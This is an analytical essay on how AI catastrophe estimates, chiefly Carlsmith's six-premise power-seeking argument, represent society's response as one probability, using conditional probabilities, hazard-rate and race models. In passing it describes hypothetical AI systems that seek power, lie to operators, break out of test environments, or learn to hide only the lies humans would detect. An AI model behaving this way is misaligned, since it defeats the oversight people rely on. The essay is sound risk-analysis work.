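# Representing society's response as a single probability in AI catastrophe estimates

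## What the single response probability is, and when it does no harm

People who estimate the probability of a catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) often break the question into steps, assign a probability to each step and multiply. At least one step depends on whether developers, governments and the public notice a dangerous system and restrain it before the harm becomes permanent. Forecasters often represent that whole response with a single probability.

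If a forecaster gives a 40% chance that society fails to stop misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues objectives its makers did not intend, a listener learns very little about the events the forecaster has in mind. The trouble might unfold over ten years while governments delay, or over six weeks. It might follow a public accident, or come without warning. The system might be somewhat better than human programmers at breaking into computers, or better than every human institution at nearly everything. A forecaster who would say 10% for the mildest of these cases and 90% for the worst could still give 40% overall, and so could one who has only pictured the ten-year case.

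Whether this vagueness does any harm depends on how the forecaster reached the 40% and what happens to it afterwards.

### Multiplying conditional probabilities

A *decomposition* is an estimate of a catastrophe's probability that a forecaster makes by multiplying the probabilities of several premises. Each probability is conditional, meaning that the forecaster judges it assuming the earlier premises are true. The *response term* is the decomposition's single conditional probability that society fails to respond adequately.

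The multiplication rests on the chain rule of probability. For three premises it runs:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

The upright bar means "given". For example, the chance of drawing two aces in a row from a full pack is 4/52 × 3/51, about 0.45%, because one ace is already gone by the second draw. Multiplying 4/52 by itself ignores the first draw and gives 0.59%. The rule works however strongly the premises depend on each other, provided that each probability already takes the earlier premises into account, which is easy to do for cards but not for the future of AI.

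### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, sets out the argument that AI systems will seek power and disempower humanity in six premises, all about the period up to 2070. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, calls this a leading formulation of the argument. The credences (degrees of belief) are Carlsmith's own from April 2021, and the last column gives their running product.

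| Premise, in plain words | Credence, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that confer real power, makes and executes plans, and understands what power over people would make possible | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
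| Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, causing more than $1 trillion of damage between them | 65% | 14% |
| This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, a drastic loss in the value of the futures open to humanity | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to about 5%, and would add a percentage point or two for cases of AI power-seeking that do not fit all six premises. Using low-end and high-end credences in the same chain gave results from roughly 1% to 40%. In May 2022 he added a note that his overall estimate had risen above 10%. The note includes no new credences for the individual premises, so it does not show whether he had become more pessimistic about society's response or about something else.

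The 5% and the 10% are historical figures, not current forecasts, though the structure is still the usual model for arguments of this kind. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports a median answer of 10.0% from AI models, which mostly named loss of control over AI as the main cause, while human experts did not converge on any figure. The models' agreement is weak evidence about the risk, since they have learned from much of the same writing. A 10% figure on its own is also no more informative about society's response than the 40% was.

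Carlsmith's fifth premise, to which he gives 40%, comes closest to a single response probability. He argues that a very large gap separates a trillion dollars of damage, which he equates to about six Hurricane Katrinas, from the disempowerment of everyone. The world might respond effectively after damage on that scale, though he thinks this is far from certain. His 40% therefore covers both how capable the systems are and how well people react to them. The total is the product of all six credences, so it changes in proportion to this one. With the other five fixed, 20% would give a total of 2.6%, and 80% would give 10.3%. Disagreement about response can matter even where the totals look close. Rohin Shah got 3 to 4% from the same premises in the Alignment Newsletter, mainly because he was more optimistic about remedies.

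Later writers include a similar step but arrange the argument differently. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, list ways humanity could survive, two of which are responses by society: a worldwide ban on dangerous research, and oversight good enough to detect and disable dangerous systems. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, place a "failure of effective intervention" between the spread of harm and a civilization-scale catastrophe. They assign it no probability and warn against multiplying the same set of factors for every kind of AI risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) treats the date of a delayed catastrophe as a separate quantity alongside the probabilities, so readers can at least see what timing the calculation assumes.

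### Correction, warnings and danger per month

A response term covers *correction*, which in Carlsmith's sense means noticing that an AI system is gaining power in unintended ways and preventing it from gaining or keeping that power. Correction includes a laboratory catching a system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shutting it down. It also includes the much harder job of eradicating a system that has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers.

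A *warning shot* is a visible, containable case of dangerous AI behaviour that gives evidence of worse to come, such as a fairly weak system lying to its operators or breaking out of a test environment. Carlsmith expects warning shots mainly from weaker systems, which are easier to correct and worse at predicting when people will catch them. *Take-off* is the transition from moderately capable AI to much more capable and riskier AI. A take-off can be fast and still continue earlier trends, and Carlsmith does not think serious risk requires a fast one.

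A *response path* is one full course of events, covering what society notices, when it acts, how strongly, and for how long. One such path, in outline, is that governments ban the largest training runs eight months after an accident and let the ban lapse two years later.

Paths differ above all in timing, and reliability engineers have a convenient way to write down danger that is spread over time. The *hazard rate* is the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, part of a statistics handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, compares it to a car's speedometer, which shows 45 miles an hour at one instant and may show something else at the next. *Cumulative hazard*, written H, is the hazard rate added up over a period. The probability that the catastrophe has happened by the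 end of the period is then

1 − e^(−H)

where e is the constant 2.718. The formula is the chain rule again. Cut the period into very short slices. The chance of getting safely through each slice, given safety so far, is one minus the small hazard in that slice. Multiply all of these together and, as the slices shrink, the product approaches e^(−H). That is the chance of getting through the whole period, and the catastrophe takes up the rest.

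Suppose, for illustration, that the hazard is a constant 0.01 a month for a year. NIST's *Exponential* gives H for a constant rate as the rate times the length of the period, so H = 0.01 × 12 = 0.12. The probability of catastrophe within the year is then 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. This is slightly less than 12% because the catastrophe can happen in a later month only if it hasn't happened in an earlier one.

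That 11% is a *no-response estimate*, which assumes society keeps behaving as it does now, whatever happens. Suppose instead that a warning comes at the start of the year and people completely remove the danger three months later. The *response lag*, the time from a warning to when a response lowers the danger, is then three months. Cumulative hazard stops rising at 0.03, and the probability of catastrophe drops to about 3%.

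Engineers can estimate the hazard rate of a fuel pump by counting failures among thousands of pumps. Nobody can do this with civilizations, so a hazard rate for AI catastrophe expresses a judgment rather than an observed frequency. The term fits well in another respect, because NIST reserves it for things that fail once and are not repaired, and permanent disempowerment is a failure of that kind.

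### The response term as an average over paths

Write E for the earlier premises in a decomposition and F for society's failure to respond adequately. Now list the response paths in such a way that exactly one of them will happen. If society fails, it fails along one of those paths, so the chance of failure is the sum of the chances of failing along each:

P(F | E) = Σ P(F and path | E)

The chain rule splits every term of that sum in two: how likely the path is, and how likely failure is on that path. Hence

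P(F | E) = Σ P(F | path, E) × P(path | E)

The response term is a weighted average of the probabilities of failure on each path. Each weight is the probability that society takes that path, given the earlier premises. The table shows one way to arrive at the 40% in the opening case. All its figures are invented for illustration.

| Response path after a warning shot | Probability of the path | Probability of failure on it | Contribution |
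|---|---|---|---|
| Strong restrictions within months, and they stay in place | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Strong restrictions, but years late | 30% | 60% | 18% |
| Brief alarm, then business as usual | 20% | 85% | 17% |
| All paths | 100% | | 40% |

If a forecaster's 40% really is this average, it leaves out nothing that affects the total. It accounts for delay, because slow paths have their own failure rates. It also accounts for feedback. If a harsh early crackdown would drive developers into secrecy, the forecaster raises the probability of failure on the paths that contain a crackdown. The identity holds however the events depend on one another, so it is a mistake to reject a response term merely because it is one number or because society's real response would be complicated. Someone with good judgment might even arrive at 40% directly, without writing out a table, and the multiplication would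 be just as accurate.

*Bias* in these estimates is the gap between the response term a forecaster used and the value they would get by averaging over all response paths using the same information. A forecaster who knows little about AI policy may therefore hold an unbiased 40% probability that the response fails, even if a better-informed colleague would put it at 15%. The difference comes from the colleague's extra information, which is separate from bias. A successful response would not show that the 40% was biased either, because at 40% success was already the more likely outcome.

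### Three routes to bias

Forecasters bias the response term when they estimate it from one path, reuse it under other conditions, or multiply it by terms correlated with it.

Estimating from one path is probably the easiest mistake to make, because people tend to think about the future in stories. Someone who pictures only the likeliest path in the table, with prompt and lasting restrictions, will say 10% and be thirty points too low. Someone who pictures the brief alarm will say 85%. Choosing a typical or middling path doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the hazard is again 0.01 a month until a response ends it, and the response lag is equally likely to be six months or ten years. The two lags give catastrophe probabilities of about 6% and 70%, which average to 38%. A forecaster who instead puts the average lag of 63 months into the formula gets 47%. That is too high because the probability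 rises quickly with delay at first and then flattens.

Errors from reuse are harder to notice, because the number may have been sound in its original context. Suppose the 40% in the table was estimated for a gradual take-off, and someone uses it in an argument about a fast one. Prompt restrictions become less likely when there is less time to agree on them. If the weights shift from 50, 30 and 20% to 10, 30 and 60% (also invented figures), the average rises to 70%, although nobody has changed their mind about how well any of the paths works.

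Carlsmith's appendix restates the argument in three premises, with credences of 65%, 35% and 20%, and the product is again about 5%. The 20% is the probability that deployed misaligned systems disempower humans on a catastrophic scale, given only that people can build such systems and that the safe kind is much harder to build. The longer version uses 40% because it assumes that a trillion dollars of damage has already happened. Each number is reasonable under its own assumptions, but a reader who moved the 40% into the three-premise version would double the total to 9% without having learned anything new about AI. The credences also depend on the date. Carlsmith gave his for 2070 and wrote that a later date would raise them.

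Correlation causes errors when a forecaster estimates the response term without assuming that the earlier premises are true. In an invented example, the world is equally likely to be careful or careless. In a careful world, developers have a 20% chance of deploying a dangerous system, and if they do, society has a 20% chance of failing to stop it. In a careless world, the chances are 80% and 60%. Averaged over the two worlds, the chance of dangerous deployment is 50% and the chance of a failed response is 40%, and multiplying these gives 20%. But the true chance of both happening is the average of 4% and 48%, which is 26%. The correct response term is 52%, because if a dangerous system has been deployed, the world is probably a careless one.

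Carlsmith himself warns of this danger. He says that people find it hard to imagine updating on the earlier premises, and so may treat the premises as less correlated than they are. He connects this worry with what Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. He also tried sampling the credences from ranges, but noted that this fails to capture some kinds of correlation. Thorstad restates the six premises as unconditional claims. That does no harm when the purpose is to examine whether each one is true, but it would not be safe to multiply credences for the unconditional versions. The same issue arises when Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne consider humanity's chances of survival, which depend partly on whether the weaknesses in one layer of protection are independent of those in the next.

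Correlation can also make the simple product too high. This happens if dangerous systems mostly get deployed in worlds where they misbehave openly, and open misbehaviour provokes a strong response. If those worlds have an 80% chance of dangerous deployment and a 20% chance of failed response, and quieter worlds have chances of 20% and 60%, the simple product is still 20%, but the true figure is 14%.

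## Finding every place where response enters an estimate

Carlsmith's 40% for permanent disempowerment comes closest to a single response probability, but he also allows for regulation, legal liability and lessons from early accidents when he sets the two probabilities before it. The 40% therefore covers only part of society's reaction, which matters to anyone who borrows it. Someone who disagrees with him about that reaction has three numbers to change.

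Response enters an estimate at every premise whose probability would change if you learned that developers, courts and governments will react to trouble much more forcefully than you expected, or that they will do nothing. For each of these premises, it helps to record which reaction matters and when it would come. It also helps to read the reasons given for a premise, because the probability of a premise about engineering may depend partly on what the author expects lawyers to do.

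### Marking Carlsmith's premises

The six premises in the earlier table concern, in order, feasibility, incentives, alignment, damage, disempowerment and catastrophe. Response barely enters the feasibility premise. Carlsmith bases his 65% on forecasts of technical progress. A long moratorium on large training runs would lower that figure, but he does not mention one among his reasons. Response barely enters the incentives premise either, because public dislike of danger is not enough to make it false. In Carlsmith's sense of the word, there are incentives to make flammable tables if people buy tables and the only ones anyone can make are flammable. His main doubt about the premise is that AI which plans and understands power may turn out not to be very useful.

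Society's response affects the alignment premise, even though the premise looks technical. The premise is that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy, and how attractive a system looks depends partly on what happens to companies whose systems misbehave. Carlsmith expects regulation, liability, public backlash and fear of personal harm to deter decision-makers from deploying systems whose safety is in doubt. He cites the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX as a precedent, which cost the company about $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. A company that expects such costs may hold a system back before it has harmed anyone, so a credible threat of response can lower the premise's probability even if nobody carries it out.

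Society's response also affects the same premise in another way. Carlsmith requires only that a system be aligned in practice, meaning that it does not seek power in the situations it actually meets. Monitoring, restricted access and penalties shape those situations. A system that would steal from an unwatched bank account might count as aligned in practice if banks watched every account. His credence in the alignment premise is also 40%, and some of the remaining 60% depends on institutions maintaining such controls.

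Response matters more openly in the damage premise, that misaligned systems together cause more than $1 trillion of damage. Carlsmith gives three reasons for the 35% chance that this premise is false, and two of them involve society. He expects a good number of warning shots first, so damage on that scale would mean that people had not responded to them adequately. He also expects market pressure, regulation and self-interest to work against such large mistakes. The third reason, that the systems might have limited capabilities or short time horizons, is mainly about the technology. He weighs these reasons against his pessimism about international coordination and his expectation that the least responsible developers will go ahead and pressure the rest.

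The threshold determines which reactions belong here. Carlsmith puts the cost of the Chernobyl nuclear accident at about $770 billion and that of Covid-19 in the United States at about $16 trillion. A single AI accident as costly as Chernobyl would therefore fall short of the threshold. People often imagine that an "AI Chernobyl" would frighten governments into a clampdown. If that clampdown prevented further damage, the damage premise in Carlsmith's chain would be false, and the 40% for disempowerment would not apply.

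That 40% covers the period from the trillion dollars of damage to 2070, and because the premise says "permanently", it also covers any later recovery of control. The premise would be false if people lost control and then regained it for good, or if they ended up sharing power with systems that they could not remove, or could remove only with losses they would not accept. Carlsmith considers such compromises possible, but thinks things would already be dire by then and doubts the arrangement would last. So the other 60% includes some outcomes that few people would call a successful response.

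The catastrophe premise is only about whether permanent disempowerment would drastically reduce the value of the future, and once disempowerment is permanent, there is no response left to estimate.

### From feedback loops to fixed numbers

When Carlsmith discusses correction at length, he describes a response that keeps changing. After a serious incident, companies might recall products, legislatures might pass laws and governments might sign agreements. A frightening enough failure could lead to worldwide bans that would have seemed out of the question before. He points out that several countries cut back nuclear power after accidents, and that the world has avoided human cloning. Each adjustment changes the conditions in which developers build and release the next systems, which changes the failures that follow. He calls these scenarios "difficult to analyze in any detail" because they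 involve so many actors and feedback loops.

A few pages later Carlsmith gives 65% for the damage and 40% for disempowerment, explaining each in about a paragraph. This is consistent, since each number can be a fair average, and he asks readers to hold his numbers lightly. But he doesn't say how much weight he gives to a prompt ban, a late one or none at all. If a treaty collapsed tomorrow, a reader would know that the 40% ought to rise but couldn't work out by how much.

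Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who reviewed the report, suggested making warning shots a separate variable. The table shows what that might look like for the damage premise, using invented figures chosen to add up to Carlsmith's 65%.

| Before any trillion-dollar damage | Probability | Chance of the damage | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clear warning | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| A warning and an inadequate response | 50% | 85% | 42.5% |
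| A warning and an adequate response | 30% | 15% | 4.5% |
| All cases | 100% | | 65% |

The split also helps with the next premise, because it shows what kind of society the forecaster should picture after the damage. Before the damage, there was a 30% chance of a warning followed by an adequate response. Given the damage, that chance falls to 4.5/65, or about 7%. In about two thirds of the cases with damage, society had a warning and mishandled it, and in the remaining 28% it had no clear warning.

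These cases call for different probabilities of disempowerment, because a government that has already mishandled one warning may well mishandle a second, while a government that has just had its first, enormous warning might react very well. A forecaster who goes straight from 65% to 40% has to keep both cases in mind without writing them down, and could easily imagine today's governments instead.

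### What the reviewers' numbers measure

Open Philanthropy asked outside readers to review the report, and twelve, including philosophers, forecasters and AI researchers, agreed to have their reviews published. The table gives the credences of eleven of them for the damage and disempowerment premises, with Carlsmith's for comparison. The fourth column is the product of the two credences. The last column gives each person's overall estimate for 2070, which some did not calculate from the premises.

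| Reviewer | Damage | Disempowerment, given the damage | Both | Overall estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 90% | 95% | 86% | 65% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 10% | 90% | 9% | 2% |
| Lifland | 90% | 80% | 72% | 30% |
| Wallace | 95% | 75% | 71% | 2% |
| Nanda | 63% | 64% | 40% | 9% |
| Levinstein | 80% | 50% | 40% | 12% |
| Tarsney | 40% | 50% | 20% | 3.5% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 40% | 26% | 5% |
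| Garfinkel | 50% | 30% | 15% | 0.4% |
| Aschenbrenner | 65% | 20% | 13% | 0.5% |
| Thorstad | 30% | 0.5% | 0.15% | 0.00002% |
| Anonymous computer scientist | over 80% | far below 1% | below 1% | below 0.001% |

Reviewers' trust in society's response can enter either the damage estimate or the disempowerment estimate, so the disempowerment column, which runs from below 1% to 95%, does not rank them by that trust. The software engineer's 90% is among the highest figures in the column, yet the engineer was optimistic about response, and thought that warning shots and feedback loops would probably prevent high-impact failures altogether. The engineer's 10% for damage reflects that optimism. The 90% is high because it assumes that the damage has happened and those defences have failed. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who gave 20% for disempowerment, thought correction would be fairly easy in most circumstances,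 and expressed this mainly in that later premise. Although the engineer's disempowerment figure is much higher, the product of the engineer's two figures is 9%, compared with 13% for Aschenbrenner.

The order reverses again if the product includes the alignment premise, to which the engineer gave 80% and Aschenbrenner 40%. The result is then 7.2% for the engineer and 5.2% for Aschenbrenner, so even the product doesn't establish who is more optimistic. Society's response affects the alignment premise too, but so does the technical difficulty of alignment, and the published figures don't separate the two. The 9% and 13% are probably the better comparison, though neither measures only trust in society.

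The confusion can cause a large error when someone moves a number from one person's chain to another's. With Carlsmith's other credences fixed, replacing his 40% for disempowerment with Daniel Kokotajlo's 95% raises the total from 5.1% to 12.2%. This is a fair test of how sensitive the total is to that one number. But a reader who took the engineer's 90% for disempowerment and kept Carlsmith's 65% for damage would get 11.6%, while taking both of the engineer's figures gives 1.8%.

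Overall estimates are no better as a guide to views about response. The engineer and the philosopher David Wallace both estimate 2%. Wallace gives only a 10% chance that the relevant AI becomes feasible by 2070, but he puts the chance of both the damage and disempowerment at 71% if misaligned systems of this kind arrive, while the engineer puts it at 9%. A survey that collected only totals would show them agreeing, even though they would disagree sharply about what governments should expect after the first serious accident.

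Superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions, have also assessed the premises. The forecasting company Good Judgment collected their answers, and Carlsmith published the medians in October 2023.

| Premise | Carlsmith, April 2021 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment | 40% | 58% |
| Damage | 65% | 25% |
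| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product of the column | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about everything up to deployment. Multiplying the feasibility, incentives and alignment premises gives 42% for them and 21% for him. But they were much less worried about what happens next. The damage and disempowerment premises together come to 1.25% on their figures and 26% on his, a factor of about 21. They also thought disempowerment was much less likely to be an existential catastrophe, but that difference is a factor of only 2.4.

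Confidence in society may not explain the whole factor of 21. Someone might give 5% to disempowerment because they expect governments to react, or because they doubt that AI systems could overpower billions of people even if governments reacted badly. Multiplying the medians for each premise also gives 0.2%, while the median overall estimate is 1%. One reason for the gap is that different people may supply the median on each premise. Still, the estimates differ most on the premises where society's response matters most, and those estimates come with the least explanation.

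### The same response in other layouts

Carlsmith's three-premise version combines everything after the alignment premise into a single figure of 20%, which covers responses to early warnings, correction after great damage, and the judgment that disempowerment would be catastrophic. Nate Soares used a similar structure in his review of the report. He put the chance of existential catastrophe at 95%, given that such systems are feasible and alignment is hard, largely because he expected civilization to respond incompetently even if warned.

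The 20% and the 95% are estimates of nearly the same thing, so they are easier to compare than most figures in the reviewers' table. Merging the premises also makes it harder to count a reaction twice. But a reader can't tell from the 95% whether the trouble is that warnings never come, that people ignore them, or that nobody finds a solution in time. Carlsmith similarly warns that using very few premises can hide how many things must go wrong for an argument's conclusion to be true.

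Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne instead start from the ways humanity could survive. In their model, humanity perishes only if all of these fail, so a ban and effective oversight each get a separate probability of success. Oversight is needed only if dangerous systems get built, so anyone estimating the chance that it works must assume that no ban has prevented them. In that world, countries may have tried and failed to agree on a ban, and inspectors may be weak for similar reasons.

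Sienicki and Sienicki divide the defences more finely, examining failures of technical alignment, evaluation, containment, governance, intervention, and finally preservation or recovery. Nearly all of these depend on people and institutions as well as engineering. Sienicki and Sienicki also separate preventing a catastrophe from avoiding a permanent outcome, such as extinction, once a catastrophe has occurred. They write the second as Q_cat.

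The distinction is useful because a society that is bad at preventing disasters may still be good at surviving them. But a forecaster who put a single figure on Q_cat would again be reducing society's response to one number, this time by averaging over catastrophes that left governments and power grids working and catastrophes that destroyed both. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that the same institutions may support both prevention and recovery. If a catastrophe happens because governments have stopped functioning, those governments cannot organise the recovery, and an estimate based on their present abilities will be too optimistic.

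Q_cat also applies only when there is a catastrophe to recover from, so it leaves out cases where people could hand power to AI without one. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a path on which people give AI more and more authority until they can no longer take it back. In his review of Carlsmith, Ben Levinstein raised the related possibility that humans might give AI systems power voluntarily.

### What a response term has to specify

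A response term is usable only if it says what event it refers to, by when, at what pace of AI progress, and which earlier responses it already assumes. Another published estimate shows how much can depend on these details. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, reviewing the book that Soares co-wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, multiplied five probabilities:

- 90% that someone builds superintelligent AI agents;
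- 30% that ordinary training fails to make them safe;
- 30% that better alignment methods fail too;
- 40% that people do not shut the AI down after near misses;
- 80% that the AI is able to kill or disempower everyone.

The product is 2.6%. The response term is the 40% chance of no shutdown, which corresponds to a 60% chance of a shutdown. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a long criticism of the review, including a section on this 60%.

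Before giving a probability of response, a forecaster has to choose whether the event is governments acting or governments making catastrophe less likely. Harms asked what the smallest sufficient warning would be, and Bentham's Bulldog suggested an AI committing murder or running a long-standing criminal enterprise. Harms was not persuaded that this would be enough. He thinks that after an AI-made bioweapon, for example, governments would probably close civilian research and spend heavily on competing state projects. That would be a success under the first definition but may well be a failure under the second.

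The date matters because a response can hold for a while and then fail. Harms asked about the 90% and learned that it covered any time up to the very distant future, whereas Carlsmith's estimates stop at 2070. A ban that lasted until 2090 would count as a success in Carlsmith's chain but might count as a failure in the 90% estimate. The superforecasters gave 1% for all of Carlsmith's premises being true by 2070. They gave 6% for an existential catastrophe from out-of-control artificial general intelligence by 2200, assuming that such AI arrives by 2070. The two questions differ in more than their dates, but a response term taken from one would need adjusting before being used in the other.

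Carlsmith says he is less sure that great damage would lead to disempowerment if take-off is slow. His 40% must therefore average over slow and fast cases, but he does not give the weights. A reader who is confident that take-off will be fast should want a higher number, which they will have to estimate themselves.

The remaining step is to check which responses the earlier premises have already counted. Suppose there is a 50% chance of an international agreement on AI that would prevent both great damage and disempowerment, and that both are certain without it. The chance of disempowerment is then 50%. But a forecaster who gives the damage premise 50% because of the agreement, and then gives the disempowerment premise 50% for the same reason, gets a product of 25%. The second figure should have been 100%, because if the damage has happened, the agreement never took effect. The forecaster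 should lower that figure only for a response that offers a new chance of preventing disempowerment. If the damage itself had a 30% chance of bringing about a new agreement that worked, the second figure would be 70% and the product 35%.

Harms accuses Bentham's Bulldog of this kind of double counting. Bentham's Bulldog includes a global ban among the reasons nobody may ever build superintelligent agents, then counts a shutdown after near misses as a separate reason for hope. But if near misses with weaker systems lead to a ban in time, no one builds the superintelligence, and the 90% already includes that possibility. Harms finds a similar overlap in the case for better alignment methods. Catching an AI scheming does not make it safe, and if catching it helps by frightening people into stopping, that effect has already been counted under the ban or the shutdown. Bentham's Bulldog had replied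 in advance that each of his probabilities assumes the other safeguards have failed. Harms answers that stating this assumption does not mean he applied it when estimating the probabilities.

The overlap with the ban probably matters less than it first seems. Removing the whole 10% chance that nobody builds superintelligence would raise the total only from 2.6% to 2.9%. The total depends much more on whether the 60% is right for a world that has already built superintelligence and failed to align it. Harms says that for a shutdown to save us, the AI has to be frightening, and people have to notice, unite against it, win, and then ban the technology more or less permanently. If each of these five steps has an 80% chance, a figure he borrows from Bentham's Bulldog's own discussion of multiplying stages, the chance of success is 33% and the total rises to 4.4%. Each step would need a chance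 of about 90% to bring the chance of success back to 60%.

Splitting either success or catastrophe into many steps makes it look unlikely, so Harms's list deserves some of the suspicion he directs at the original estimate. His last step also seems too demanding, since his own paraphrase of the estimate requires the ban to last only until researchers solve alignment. He proposes reducing the argument to two stages: whether anyone builds superintelligence, and whether things go well if they do. That would remove most of the double counting, but it would tell the reader even less about what kind of response the forecaster expects.

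Leaving a response out is the opposite mistake, and it makes the estimate too high. A forecaster might judge the damage premise on technical grounds alone, planning to account for society's response in the disempowerment premise. But the disempowerment premise assumes that the trillion dollars of damage has already happened, so the estimate omits responses that would have prevented it. In the invented table of warning shots, assuming that society mishandles every warning raises the chance of the damage from 65% to 86%. With Carlsmith's other credences unchanged, the total rises from 5.1% to 6.8%.

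## Setting the speed of response against the speed of danger

An effective response can still come too late. If governments agree on a worldwide ban three years after a serious accident, the ban helps only if people are still in control by then. A response term therefore depends on both how fast people respond and how soon the danger turns into catastrophe.

A forecaster can represent the speed of response and the speed of danger by treating them as a race. Society fails if the catastrophe comes before an effective response, which here means one that removes the danger for good.

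### A race between two rates

Suppose that dangerous systems already exist, that the catastrophe has a constant hazard rate c, and that an effective response arrives at a constant rate r, both per year. In any very short slice of time, the chance of the catastrophe is c times the length of the slice, and the chance of the response is r times its length. If the race ends in that slice, the probability that the catastrophe ended it is c/(c + r). Because the rates never change, this share is the same in every slice, so it also holds for the race as a whole:

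P(fail) = c/(c + r)

Integration gives the same answer. The chance that neither event has happened by time t is e^(−(c + r)t), and adding up c × e^(−(c + r)t) over all future times gives c/(c + r). With invented rates of c = 0.1 and r = 0.5 a year, the probability that society fails is 0.1/0.6, or about 17%.

That is too optimistic for most real institutions, because a constant r allows an effective response on the very first day. Companies need time to notice a problem, and legislatures need time to pass laws. So add a fixed lag L, during which no response can take effect. To succeed, society has to get through the lag without a catastrophe, which has probability e^(−cL), and then win the race, which has probability r/(r + c). The probability of failure is whatever remains:

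P(fail) = 1 − e^(−cL) × r/(r + c)

With the same rates and a lag of two years, e^(−0.2) is 0.82 and r/(r + c) is 0.83. Their product is 0.68, so society fails 32% of the time.

In this example, society loses about one race in three, even though the response takes four years on average and the catastrophe would take ten (1/c) if nobody responded. The four years are the two-year fixed lag plus an average random wait of two years (1/r). Comparing the averages makes society's odds look better than they are, because an event with a constant hazard rate often comes well before its average date. The catastrophe has an 18% chance of coming during the two-year lag alone.

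The fixed lag can fall anywhere in the process. The answer is 32% whether governments do nothing for two years and then respond at rate r, or reach a decision at rate r and then take two years to carry it out. If the wait follows some other pattern, the probability of success is the average of e^(−c × wait) over all possible waits. This is the same average over response paths as before, with each path reduced to its delay.

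The formula assumes that the catastrophe eventually happens if nobody responds. With r at zero it gives 100%, however small c is. That assumption is too strong for many arguments. In Carlsmith's chain, the systems that caused a trillion dollars of damage might still be unable to disempower everyone, even if nobody responded. A forecaster who puts a 50% chance on their being unable to should halve the 32% to 16%. Adding a deadline makes less difference in this example. The estimate is still about 32% if it covers only the first ten years, because either the catastrophe or the response has almost always happened by then. If it covers only the first three years, it falls to 24%.

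Constant rates also leave out responses that change the danger and danger that grows as AI improves, so the formula is better for checking a response term than for producing a forecast.

### Reusing a response term at a different speed

Suppose faster AI progress triples c to 0.3 a year, while institutions keep their old pace. The chance of getting through the two-year lag drops to 55%, the chance of winning the race after that drops to 63%, and the chance that society fails rises to 66%. Using the 32% estimate for slow progress in an argument about fast progress would therefore understate the chance of failure by more than half, and the reverse mistake would roughly double it.

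The table adds two cases in which institutions speed up as well. All the figures are invented.

| Case | c per year | r per year | Fixed lag | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2 years | 32% |
| Danger comes three times as fast | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2 years | 66% |
| Response rate also triples, but the fixed lag stays | 0.3 | 1.5 | 2 years | 54% |
| Everything happens three times as fast | 0.3 | 1.5 | 8 months | 32% |

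The last case returns to 32% because only the speed of the response relative to the danger matters. A forecaster who expects fast AI progress therefore still has to consider whether institutions will speed up with it. The 54% case applies if officials use AI to reach decisions faster but still have to wait for the same parliamentary calendar.

Carlsmith makes a similar argument in words. If highly capable systems arrive very soon after the first significant warning shots, researchers and decision-makers have less time to take the evidence into account. He would therefore prefer warning shots to come early. But he grants in a footnote that people can make some decisions quickly, such as recalling a product, a point he credits to Ben Garfinkel, a reviewer of the report.

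Garfinkel's point means that some responses have a better chance than others even in a fast take-off. With c at 0.3 a year, the chance of a catastrophe is about 0.6% during a one-week recall, compared with 45% during two years of treaty negotiations. A forecaster considering a fast take-off should therefore ask which quick measures would be enough. A recall, for instance, works only if the company still controls every copy of the system.

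Slow progress doesn't guarantee success either. Garfinkel argued that if AI improves gradually, people should notice a serious problem well before it becomes catastrophic and have time to work on solutions. Carlsmith thinks relying on this would be overoptimistic. People can recognise a problem without being able to solve it, and some fixes change only the behaviour people can see. For example, developers who penalise a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies they would detect. Some developers may also carry on because they think the risk is lower than others do, or because they want the profit.

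Carlsmith uses climate change as an example of a slow failure. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896. The issue began to reach the highest levels of government in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, but the problem was still getting worse when he wrote. He acknowledges many differences from AI, including that harm from AI could be more immediate and easier to attribute. The comparison still shows that a low c helps little if r is also low. If both are 0.02 a year, society fails half the time, even with no fixed lag.

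### How long the window might be

The window is the time between the first AI systems capable of causing a catastrophe and the catastrophe, if nobody stops it. In the race formula, the window's average length is 1/c. Nobody has measured this length, and Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, published with Carlsmith's replies, shows that two people who have thought carefully about the same argument can disagree widely about it.

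Soares thinks things will go badly if alignment takes longer than the time between the first team building a sufficiently capable system and someone deploying one, even if alignment isn't extraordinarily difficult. The deployer might be a rival team, or the first team acting out of incompetence or under pressure from competitors. He thinks that making this interval much longer would take coordination across the whole of civilization, and that we aren't capable of it.

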